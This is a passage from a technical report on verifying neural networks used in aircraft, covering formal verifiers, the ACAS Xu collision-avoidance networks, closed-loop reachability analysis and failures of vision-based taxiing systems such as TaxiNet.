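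Researchers have also adapted the strictest criterion in DO-178C, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In the network version, a unit in one layer is treated as the decision and the units in the layer before it as the conditions. Testers look for two inputs between which only one unit in the earlier layer switches, and check that the later unit changes too. This would require tests inside the spike, since only inputs there can switch the last three units one at a time. A tester could still choose 0.5001 and 0.5199, where the error is only 0.01.

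The criterion also covers only a tiny share of the possible behaviour in larger networks. A network with six hidden layers of 50 units has 12,500 pairs of units in neighbouring layers, but up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns of active and inactive units. Many of those patterns can never occur, but it is hard to tell which.

The evidence that test sets with higher coverage find more faults is poor. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated test sets designed to raise neuron coverage. The sets with higher coverage found fewer defects, and their inputs were less natural. This does not settle the value of stricter coverage criteria, but it is a good reason not to treat a coverage percentage as evidence of safety.

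In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024), NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues ask for evidence of how well the input space and the data cover the requirements, along with formal methods. They do not specify how much evidence is enough.

### Proving a property over a region

Formal verification starts from a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. For the network with the spike, the region could be x from −1 to 1, and the condition could be that y stays within 0.1 of x. A verifier searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the condition. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time and leaves the result unknown.

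ReLUs make exact proofs possible because each one has only two cases. An active unit outputs its input, and an inactive unit outputs zero. Once the verifier has assumed a case for every unit, the whole network is a linear formula, which standard software can check. The network is a straight line between the points where a unit switches, so the largest error must lie at one of those points or at an end of the range, which makes the spike easy to find.

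A network with hundreds of units has far too many combinations of active and inactive units to check one by one. Verifiers therefore also use bound propagation, which computes a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. If this range means the unit is always active or always inactive, the verifier doesn't need to check both cases.

The ranges can be much too wide. Consider

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1

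The true output is always 0. Interval arithmetic uses only the fact that each term lies between 0 and 1, not that both terms come from the same x, so it puts y between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, which is the range [−1, 1]. This is called over-approximation. It is safe because the true output is always inside the computed range, but it may fail to prove something true.

A better method keeps the connection to x. Over this region, ReLU(x) is never below x/2 and never above (x + 1)/2. Subtracting one bound from the other gives

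y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2

and likewise y ≥ −1/2, which halves the range. Case splitting then removes the remaining error. When x is positive, both terms are x and y = x − x = 0. When x is negative, both terms are zero. The leading verifiers combine these two techniques, choosing the linear bounds by optimisation and splitting where the bounds are still too loose.

Cutting the input region into small pieces would also work here. With 2,000 pieces, plain interval arithmetic bounds y within 0.001 of zero. But cutting each of five inputs into 2,000 would give 3.2 × 10¹⁶ pieces, which is why having few inputs helps so much and why verifiers still need better bounds.

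### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case for this work is ACAS Xu, the version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. It reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about whether it would fit on certified avionics hardware. Researchers trained 45 neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table.

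Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. It scores each of the five possible advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed Reluplex to prove properties of these networks, because 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out a faulty alert in cases that were not simulated. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and corrects the violations one by one. It splits a unit into its two cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting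 about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, 4 ran out of time | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
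| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Each proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Ran out of time | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

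Three more properties held for one network each and took between 6 and 50 hours to prove.

The last property in the table failed because the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to imitate. Simulations had already suggested this, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of the second property turned out to be acceptable, so the property needed correcting rather than the networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn advisory they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

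Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advice. At one of five test points, they found that moving each input by up to 0.05 on the network's scale could change the advice, and proved that moving each by up to 0.025 could not. They could prove this kind of stability for all inputs at once only on small networks, because the proof has to compare two copies of the network.

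Deciding such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network, but verifiers have improved quickly on real networks. The organisers of an annual competition give each verifier 116 seconds per ACAS Xu problem. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) note in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that verification of the same problems originally took from seconds to days, and sometimes never finished.

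### How far to trust a verifier

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition ranked 13 tools, up from seven in 2025. α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The problems ranged from ACAS Xu to image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers had an AI coding agent write it over two months.

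Verifiers can have bugs too, and some gave wrong answers. Vibecheck had no answers marked incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, α,β-CROWN had one, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94. One newcomer had 955, partly because of a bug that corrupted counterexamples.

For certification, wrongly reporting that a property holds is more serious than reporting a false counterexample, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, while a false report that a property holds is much harder to detect. The organisers therefore include problems where the right answer is known. One benchmark described by Kaulen and colleagues contains counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find, so any tool that reports a proof there probably has a bug. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a proof that other software can check.

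Rounding can also make a proof unreliable, because a verifier may reason about exact numbers while the aircraft's computer rounds every result. A property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof could then fail in flight. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs could contain rounding errors. Engineers can reduce the risk by proving a slightly stricter property than they need.

Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark for these tools, consisting of networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. It described checks of correctness and robustness as crucial to showing "the absence of unintended functionalities". One property in the benchmark, for example, requires the estimate to stay within an expected range for given sensor readings. A proof covers only the listed properties.

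### A correct network in an unsafe loop

All the properties so far concern a single pass through the network. The delayed heading controller from earlier in this report shows what they can miss. Suppose training produces a network with two units:

u = −1.2·ReLU(x) + 1.2·ReLU(−x)

This equals −1.2·x. A verifier could prove that for every heading error of up to 10 degrees, the commanded turn opposes the error and never exceeds 12 degrees. But with the late sensor, the heading still swings back and forth with growing amplitude.

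To rule this out, engineers need a property of the loop, such as "the heading error never exceeds 3 degrees in the next minute". That requires a model of the aircraft as well as the network. Closed-loop reachability analysis checks such properties by following a whole set of possible states through time:

1. Start with every state the aircraft might be in, such as a range of heights and climb rates.
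2. Use bound propagation to find all the commands the network could give for those states.
3. Put the states and commands into the plant's equations to get a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether this set touches the unsafe region. If not, repeat from the second step until the time limit.

If no set touches the unsafe region, no flight from the starting states can reach it within the time limit, provided the plant equations are right.

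### Collision avoidance as a loop

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools for this kind of analysis. One of their 12 test problems is VerticalCAS, a vertical relative of ACAS Xu. It has nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and tells the pilot once a second whether to climb, descend or carry on. Let h be the intruder's height relative to the pilot's own aircraft, v the aircraft's climb rate and a its vertical acceleration. Each second,

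h(next) = h − v − a/2 and v(next) = v + a

The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending towards it. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart in height at each of the next ten seconds. Most advisories allow the pilot a range of accelerations, so the tools tested the middle value and the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach, the two tools that tested both, gave the same result in every case and took less than half a second for each.

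| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 feet per second | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 feet per second | Violated | Violated |

The violations in the last two rows may not be due to the networks, because no advice could have met the requirement from all the starting states in those rows. The largest acceleration the model allows is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft descending at 28.5 feet per second that pulls up this hard from the start still loses 35.5 feet in two seconds, leaving at most 97.5 feet of separation. At 25.5 feet per second it loses 29.5 feet, which is too much if the intruder starts 129 feet below. The aircraft are at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so a violation here is not a near collision.

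The proofs also fall short of the full requirement, which covers every choice the pilot could make. A pilot who picks the worst acceleration at each second may not produce the worst flight, because a different choice could lead the network to give different advice later.

Bak and Tran (2022) analysed ACAS Xu itself in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They started from collisions and repeatedly calculated which states could have led to them one step earlier. To keep the calculation manageable, they rounded the states to a grid, and refined the grid whenever the proof failed. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the original networks let the aircraft collide.

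These are the same early prototype networks for which Reluplex had proved many properties. The earlier proofs were correct, but instructing an aircraft to turn whenever an intruder is close ahead does not ensure that the sequence of turns avoids it.

### How errors build up

A reachability tool can also fail to prove that a safe loop is safe. Suppose the plant obeys x(next) = x + u and the network computes u = −0.5·x, so the error x halves at every step. If x starts in [−1, 1], a tool that records only ranges puts u in [−0.5, 0.5] and the next state in [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps its range extends to about 58 in each direction, while the true error is below 0.001. The cause is the same as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), because the tool does not track how u depends on x.

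Better tools keep a linear relation between the two and add a small allowance for the network's curves. If they know that u is within 0.1 of −0.5·x, the range r obeys

r(next) = 0.5·r + 0.1

and settles at 0.2. The loop's own stability keeps the errors under control. If the loop removed only 5% of the error at each step, the range would settle at 2 instead, ten times as wide. Frequent control steps can therefore make a proof harder, since each one corrects little and adds its own allowance. Sasaki and colleagues suspect this in a problem where a cart balances a pole, with a command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. Only CORA could handle it, and only for a smaller set of starting states.

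The drone results show that the choice of method affects both how long a proof takes and how wide a range of starting states it covers. The controller must bring a quadrotor to a set height and hold it there for the rest of a five-second flight, starting from uncertain positions and velocities. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the controller does this. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to split the set of starting states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove it only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower, although simulations suggested that the controller worked.

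Training a network on sets of states instead of single points can make it easier to verify. In a task where a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a network trained on sets and 412 seconds to verify one trained on single points.

Closed-loop analysis is still far behind the analysis of networks alone. None of the controllers in the 2026 comparison had more than about a thousand units, and the tools could solve essentially the same problems as in 2025. Again, no tool that was tried on the spacecraft-docking problem solved it.

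### What the plant models leave out

The quadrotor model describes the vehicle's motion in detail but assumes that commanded thrust and torque take effect instantly. The airplane model in the same comparison is simpler. It sets the mass, the main moments of inertia and gravity to 1, and the network commands forces and moments directly, with no separate aerodynamics. Neither model includes sensor delays or a limit on actuator speed, which was crucial on the X-15.

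A difference in how tools model the timing of a controller's commands can be enough to reverse the result. Three of the tools modelled a network that gives a pendulum a new command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, as the problem specifies. They proved that the pendulum reaches the required range of angles in time. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a network that responds continuously. For the same network and pendulum, it found a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late.

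Engineers can add an actuator or a delay to the plant model, but each addition gives the tool more states to track. The delayed heading loop, for instance, needs the previous error as well as the current one. With a realistic actuator, bending modes and filters, an aircraft model may soon be too large for the tools to analyse.

### Searching for failures by simulation

Simulators can include all of these effects. In falsification, a program runs many simulated flights in search of one that breaks a requirement. It usually measures how close each flight came to failing, for example by the smallest separation between two aircraft, and adjusts the starting state or the wind to bring the next flight closer to failure.

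This works well when failures are easy to reach. In the airplane problem, the three tools that tried it found a violation within seconds. JuliaReach started from the highest allowed value of every velocity and angle, and the airplane drifted too far sideways within 0.7 seconds. CORA and JuliaReach then enclosed the failing flight in a reachable set to check that numerical error in the simulation had not caused the apparent failure.

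If the search finds nothing, the evidence is much weaker. The spike in the earlier network takes up 1% of the input range, so 300 random tests have about a 95% chance of hitting it. If a network had five inputs and the fault took up 1% of each input's range, a random test would hit it on average once in 10 billion tries. Following the trend from one test to the next would not help, because the output is exactly right outside the spike.

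SobolBox, a falsification tool in the 2026 verifier competition, spreads its samples evenly, then searches near the highest and lowest outputs. If no sample it tries breaks the property, it can report that the property holds, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". Ladner and colleagues recorded two incorrect results for it. For an aircraft, falsification is better used to find faults before attempting a proof, or to test effects that the proof's plant model leaves out.

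### Learned stability certificates

Reachability analysis covers a limited time, and its errors can grow with every step. A Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity used in stability proofs for adaptive controllers, avoids both problems because the verifier has to analyse only one step. If the function falls at every step from every state in a region, and the aircraft cannot jump out of the region, the aircraft stays there and settles on its target, however long the flight lasts.

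It is difficult to find such a function by hand for a network controller, so researchers train a second network to serve as the function. Training alone does not prove that the function never rises between the training examples, so a verifier checks the whole region. If it finds a state where the function rises, the developers can add that state to the training data, then train and check again.

The heading controller has a certificate simple enough to write down. With a gain of 0.5 and no delay, the error halves at each step. The function

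V = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

is just the size of the error, so it halves too. This is a complete proof of stability from a network with two units.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a more realistic problem, a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The team trained the controller and the Lyapunov function V together. The verifier has to confirm the stability condition in randomly chosen rings around the target, each containing the states where V lies between two values. Kaulen and colleagues report that a new way of discarding parts of the region already proved safe can more than halve the running time for such problems.

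To keep the problem simple for verifiers, the team also replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof about this model holds for the real equations only if it allows for how far the model can differ from them. In the heading example, suppose the model's prediction of the next heading error can be off by up to 0.05 degrees. The next value of V is then at most 0.5·V + 0.05, which is below V only when V is above 0.1. The certificate still shows that the heading returns to within about 0.1 degrees of its target, but it no longer shows that the error disappears.

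Omitting a delay is more serious. If the heading sensor is one step late and the gain is still 0.5, the loop remains stable but the proof fails. For example, if the previous error was 1 degree and the current error is 0, the next error is −0.5 degrees, so V rises from 0 to 0.5. The developers would have to add the previous error to the state and train a new certificate.

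## Machine vision in the control loop

The proofs in the previous section start from a range for each input, but engineers cannot write useful ranges for the pixels of a camera image. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway or taxiway ahead, takes 216,000 numbers as input, three for each pixel. Most combinations of those numbers look like random noise, and nobody could define the region containing only those that look like a runway.

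Requirements run into the same difficulty. An engineer can require an aircraft to stay within 10 metres of the centreline, but a requirement on the network would have to begin with something like "whenever the image shows a runway", and nobody can define that in terms of pixels. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about images that software has shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. With 256 shades of grey, there are still about 10³⁰⁸ possible images. (Sydney Katz is not the Katz who developed Reluplex.) *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) finds no established way to model the range of images that a system might meet in the real world.

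A vision network's errors depend on where the aircraft is, which depends on the network's earlier estimates. The aircraft can therefore steer into a place where the network is wrong and stay there.

### A marking that pulls the aircraft off the runway

Katz and colleagues model a small Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. Let p be its distance to the right of the centreline in metres, and θ the angle of its nose to the right in degrees. The controller does not know p and θ, so it steers by the network's estimates of them, P and Q. For small angles, the published equations become

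dp/dt = 0.087·θ

dθ/dt = −0.74·P − 0.44·Q

If the estimates are exact, the aircraft returns to the centreline from a few metres away in about 15 seconds, with almost no overshoot.

Now suppose the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, and a painted stripe runs along 100 metres of the 2,000-metre runway, 11 metres right of the centreline. When the aircraft is beside the stripe and more than 4 metres right of centre, the network measures position from the stripe instead of the centreline, so P = p − 11. Everywhere else its estimates are exact. If engineers tested the network on images spread evenly over the runway, it would be wrong on only 1.5% of them, and the average error would be about 17 centimetres.

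The table follows two aircraft that start where the stripe begins, both pointing straight ahead.

| Time | Position, starting 3 m right | Position, starting 5 m right | Network's estimate for the aircraft starting at 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0 m | 5.0 m | −6.0 m |
| 4 s | 2.1 m | 6.7 m | −4.3 m |
| 8 s | 1.0 m | 8.9 m | −2.1 m |
| 12 s | 0.4 m | 10.2 m | −0.8 m |

The second aircraft leaves the runway after about 11 seconds, but its own estimates shrink steadily towards zero, as they would if it were returning to the centreline.

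The same errors would do little harm if they were scattered at random, although the network's average accuracy would be the same. At 20 images a second, one error turns the nose by about 0.4 degrees, and the correct outputs that follow undo the turn. The stripe is dangerous because it causes an error on every image while the aircraft is beside it, and each error moves the aircraft further into the region where the network fails.

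### Failures that simulation found in TaxiNet

The example simplifies a real finding by Chakraborty and Bansal, who studied TaxiNet on a runway in the X-Plane flight simulator (*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, 2022). They divided the aircraft's sideways position, distance along the runway and heading into a grid of about a million points, rendered the camera image at each one and recorded how the network would steer. From this they calculated which starting points eventually lead the aircraft off the runway. The work took about six and a half hours, and they estimated that simulating a separate run from every point would have taken more than two months.

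From one group of starting points, the network misidentified a marking at the side of the runway as the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft taxied normally. It also taxied normally from the same point at night, because the marking was too dark to see. But elsewhere on the runway, darkness hid the centreline from an aircraft near the left edge, which then went off the runway.

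The unsafe region was also larger on the right of the centreline than on the left. The camera is mounted on the right wing, so it captures less of the runway when the aircraft is right of the centreline. With perfect position estimates, the two sides would have been equally safe. The asymmetry comes from how the network interacts with the camera's position, so inspecting the network alone would not reveal it.

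Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched a wider range of conditions. Their software varied the time of day, clouds, rain, starting position and heading, then let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Some runs started as much as 8 metres away, so the researchers allowed 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres. In about 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met this requirement 55% of the time and left the runway 9% of the time. When given the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, the controller passed the tests it had failed, so the failures came from the estimates.

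One cause of TaxiNet's erratic performance was an intersection about 1,450 metres along the runway, where a crossing runway interrupts the painted lines. Another was the aircraft's own shadow, which moved across the picture in the afternoon. TaxiNet did badly on clear afternoons but better under dark cloud, and the erratic performance disappeared when the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator.

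They then retrained the network in several ways, keeping the number of training images the same.

| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Trained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Trained on more evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Trained with extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version handled the intersection better but was worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the team continued training the network from the second row with 20% more images, all from around the intersection, and its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Retraining to fix one fault can therefore create others elsewhere, so developers have to repeat the closed-loop tests each time. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is not good enough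 for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never meant this prototype for service.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Simulated runs cover only the conditions that someone tries. Katz and colleagues wanted a proof, so they replaced the camera with a second neural network that draws runway images. The method has six steps:

1. Collect images at known positions and headings. The team took 10,000 from X-Plane and shrank them to 8 by 16 pixels.
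2. Train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator draws images while a second network tries to tell them from the originals. The generator receives the aircraft's position and heading, plus two extra numbers that account for other differences between images, such as whether a centreline dash is in view.
3. Train a smaller generator to imitate the first, using only ReLUs and simple layers that a verifier can handle.
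4. Connect the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, and each has a known range.
5. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, find the largest and smallest steering commands that any values of the two extra numbers could produce.
6. Use the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeat.

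The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided its nose does not point too far from the centreline. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

Because the proof covers the worst image at every step, it can account for the stripe in the worked example, provided the generator can produce the misleading image. The analysis would then include that image at every step and would not classify the starting point as safe. If the generator cannot produce the stripe, the proof does not cover it.

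Katz and colleagues trained the generator on a 200-metre stretch beginning about 300 metres down the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal found their misleading marking on the same simulated runway at around 110 metres, before that stretch begins. They tested a larger network, so their result does not contradict the proof, but it shows how easily a real hazard can lie outside the generator's training data.

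To measure how well the generator covered its training images, the team calculated the distance from each one to the nearest image the generator could draw. In the worst match, the edge line was off by a slight angle. This measure is useful for comparing generators. An alternative generator, for example, drew only the gaps between the centreline dashes, so any proof that used it would have left out the dashes. But the measure cannot detect images missing from the training set. The team also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because the extremes produced odd-looking pictures. That is reasonable if real cameras never produce such pictures, but nobody has shown this.

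*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) improves the generator by tying each extra input to a physical quantity, such as lighting. In the earlier design these inputs had no physical meaning, so a range of 0.8 did not correspond to any particular range of weather or light. On held-out taxiing images, the smallest version of the new generator, with 50,000 parameters, was more accurate than the original, which had 2.76 million.

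However, Akinwande and colleagues ran their new verification procedure only on a car that brakes for an obstacle. With an existing generator of grey images, the procedure settled all 10,000 groups of starting states, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% undecided. With their own generator of colour images, the procedure has settled just over 80% so far. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces, and they trained and tested it on simulated images. The proofs have become much stronger since 2021, but the link to a real camera still rests on measured similarity.

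### Replacing perception with error probabilities

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoid modelling images altogether. They replace both the camera and TaxiNet with a table of how often the network gives each answer:

1. Sort the aircraft's sideways position into five classes and its heading into three.
2. Run TaxiNet on 11,108 test images from Boeing and count how often it puts each true class into each class.
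3. Turn the counts into probabilities.
4. Build a model that repeats four operations: take the true state, draw an estimate at random from the table, choose a steering action and move the aircraft.
5. Calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from its direction.

The heading table looks like this:

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
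|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The published tables and steering rules are simple enough that a reader can work out the first two decisions by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, has a 61% chance of continuing straight, a 27% chance of turning right and a 12% chance of turning left. After a right turn, it is to the right of the centreline and pointing right. The controller then has a 3.7% chance of turning it right again, which takes it past the heading limit in this coarse model. The aircraft therefore has about a 1% chance of breaking the limit by its second decision.

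The calculation takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps in one version of the model. It works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of test images, but this calculation could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

The method's main weakness is that it draws a new estimate at random at every step, and its modelled state does not include distance along the taxiway. It models the aircraft's motion, but treats a lasting error as a series of brief ones. It also assumes that the test images are independent samples from the conditions in service, and that those conditions do not change. In the worked example, the stripe affects 5% of the images taken 5 metres right of centre. In the model, the aircraft would receive 19 correct estimates for every wrong one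 and would almost certainly return to the centreline. In fact, it would leave the runway from more than 2% of the starting points at that distance from centre, because every estimate beside the stripe is wrong.

Engineers can reduce the problem by adding more of the surroundings to the state, but they then need enough test images for each combination. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does this for light, with separate error tables for bright and dark images of the taxiway. Engineers could do the same for markings, with a separate table for each stretch of taxiway.

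The network cannot supply the missing distance itself. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) notes that TaxiNet estimates only the offset from the centreline and cannot tell where on the airport the aircraft is. The paper still describes autonomous taxiing as an unsolved problem.

### Vision-based landing

Research on landing covers more of the task, but outsiders can examine less of it. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents datasets for autonomous landing, some systems detect the runway, estimate the aircraft's position relative to it and guide the aircraft, in simulators or in flight. Other researchers have proved that a network that locates reference points for estimating an aircraft's position is robust to small changes in the image. *LARD 2.0* describes landing by vision alone as technically feasible, but says that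 most studies use private data or images from a single simulator, and rarely describe their operational design domain in detail.

Accuracy figures for vision networks are hard to interpret because a network tested at one airport in clear weather may have the same error rate as one tested at 50 airports in rain. One response is for the network to output an estimate of its own uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), which had Airbus funding, combines this estimate with a monitor during flight.

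### A safety argument at the highest assurance level

The most detailed attempt to argue that such a system is safe is *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), by a team at General Electric's aerospace and research companies. The FAA sponsored the report and published it in July 2026, but it is not FAA policy. It describes a hypothetical system that lines the aircraft up with the runway centre after touchdown, for example when the pilots are incapacitated. The team assigns the system level A because a failure could be catastrophic. As described earlier, neither EASA's initial policy nor the first issue of ED-324 would accept machine learning at that level.

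The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own network through a filter that rejects images unlike the training data. The flight management system compares the networks' three estimates of position and heading and sends commands to the autopilot.

The team argues for the three Overarching Properties separately, with a list of premises for each that the developer must support with evidence.

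**Intent** depends on the requirements and the data. The requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable. Because a network learns its detailed behaviour from data, the training images must also suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no wrong or malicious examples.

Correctness depends on how the developers train the network and check it against the requirements. Verification is a separate activity that tests the network on data the developers have not used, first as a trained model and then on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. The team wants the two activities kept apart so that nobody tunes the network to the verification data.

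**Innocuity** is the hardest of the three. Nobody can sort a network's weights into those that serve a requirement and those that do not, so the team asks developers to identify every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect and to write a requirement that addresses each one. Some of these requirements may apply to equipment that receives the network's output. The team argues that if every failure condition has a remedy, no part of the component can cause unacceptable harm.

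This is close to the wider reading of innocuity discussed earlier, because it covers harm from parts that the requirements call for. A wrong answer to an ordinary but unfamiliar image counts as a failure condition, even though the team regards occasional wrong answers as normal for a network. The weak point is the word "every", because the report acknowledges in a footnote that it is hard to prove mathematically that the list of failure conditions is complete. Its example lists only two for the network: sensitivity to disturbances such as noise or tilt, and input unlike the training data. The stripe in the worked example could fit neither description, since the image may be sharp, ordinary and similar to many training images.

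#### What the evidence covers

The report's experimental evidence comes from a small public network that reads 8-by-16-pixel images. Its developers trained it on about 179,000 images and kept 26,000 for testing. Its loss, which adds the squared errors in position and heading, was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but 15.7 at night. Training only on night images raised the night loss to 21.6. The network performs worse at night, but the loss doesn't measure how many metres the aircraft would be off course, or whether the errors occur together in one place.

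All the images come from a camera on the right wing at one simulated runway, the one Katz and colleagues used. The report gives no test results for the nose and left-wing cameras in the proposed design, and describes no run in which the network's estimates steer an aircraft. Its sample requirements include computing the heading angle, but they give no accuracy for it and do not mention sideways position.

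The protection against wrong answers relies on comparing the three networks' outputs. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This would catch independent errors, but networks trained on similar images could all mistake the same stripe for the centreline, and would then agree. The report does not give the length of a cycle. At one image a second, the rate at which the researchers collected data, ten cycles would last nearly as long as the aircraft in the worked example takes to leave the runway. If no pilot is supervising, one of the two cases the report considers, an announcement is useful only if the aircraft has another way to steer.

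Luettig and colleagues treat this shared weakness more strictly in their peripheral-detection study. For emergency lighting, which is level A, the safety assessment calls for backups that differ from each other, so that one mistake cannot disable them all. Their problem is also easier, because the network compares a measured current-voltage curve with laboratory references at startup, and its output does not change the next measurement the way steering changes the next image.

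Paul and colleagues end their report with questions they could not answer, including how to define an abnormal image, how to assign a network a failure probability like that of a conventional sensor, how to test whether a dataset is representative, and how to detect a network's failures in flight. The report is therefore more useful as a list of what an applicant must show than as evidence that anyone can yet show it.

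Agogino and colleagues take a similar position in their 2024 NASA report. They ask developers to show that a learned component contributes correctly to the aircraft's functions and does not contribute to aircraft-level failures. They want evidence of its performance during development, after training, and after conversion into a form the aircraft's computer can run. They also count image preparation as part of the learned component, whereas Paul and colleagues assign it to the equipment that feeds the network and verify it separately. Including it seems safer for this network, because the preparation step averages the brightest pixels in each block, which makes runway markings stand out, including any that might mislead the network.

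### Which image tests include the aircraft's motion

Developers can choose from many tests for vision networks, but most examine images one at a time.

| Test | What it can show | Does it include the aircraft's motion? |
|---|---|---|
| Data coverage | Which operating conditions the images represent | No |
| Altered weather or lighting in single images | How much the estimate changes | No |
| Proof of robustness to small pixel changes | A limit on the change in the estimate | No |
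| Physical adversarial patterns | Whether a painted or printed pattern misleads the network | Only if the network steers during the test |
| Explanation methods | Which parts of an image influence the estimate | No |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whether the aircraft stays within limits in the runs tried | Yes |
| Proof with an image generator | Whether it stays within limits for every image the generator can draw | Yes |
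| Error probabilities | The estimated chance of leaving the limits | Yes, but it can miss lasting errors |

Data coverage is necessary but easy to overstate, because engineers need to cover combinations of conditions. A dataset could contain many images of afternoons and many of clear skies but few of clear afternoons, which is when TaxiNet's shadow problem appeared. Ten settings for each of the six quantities that Fremont and colleagues varied would give a million combinations for a single airport. Even a dataset that included them all would not show which images the aircraft encounters once the network is steering.

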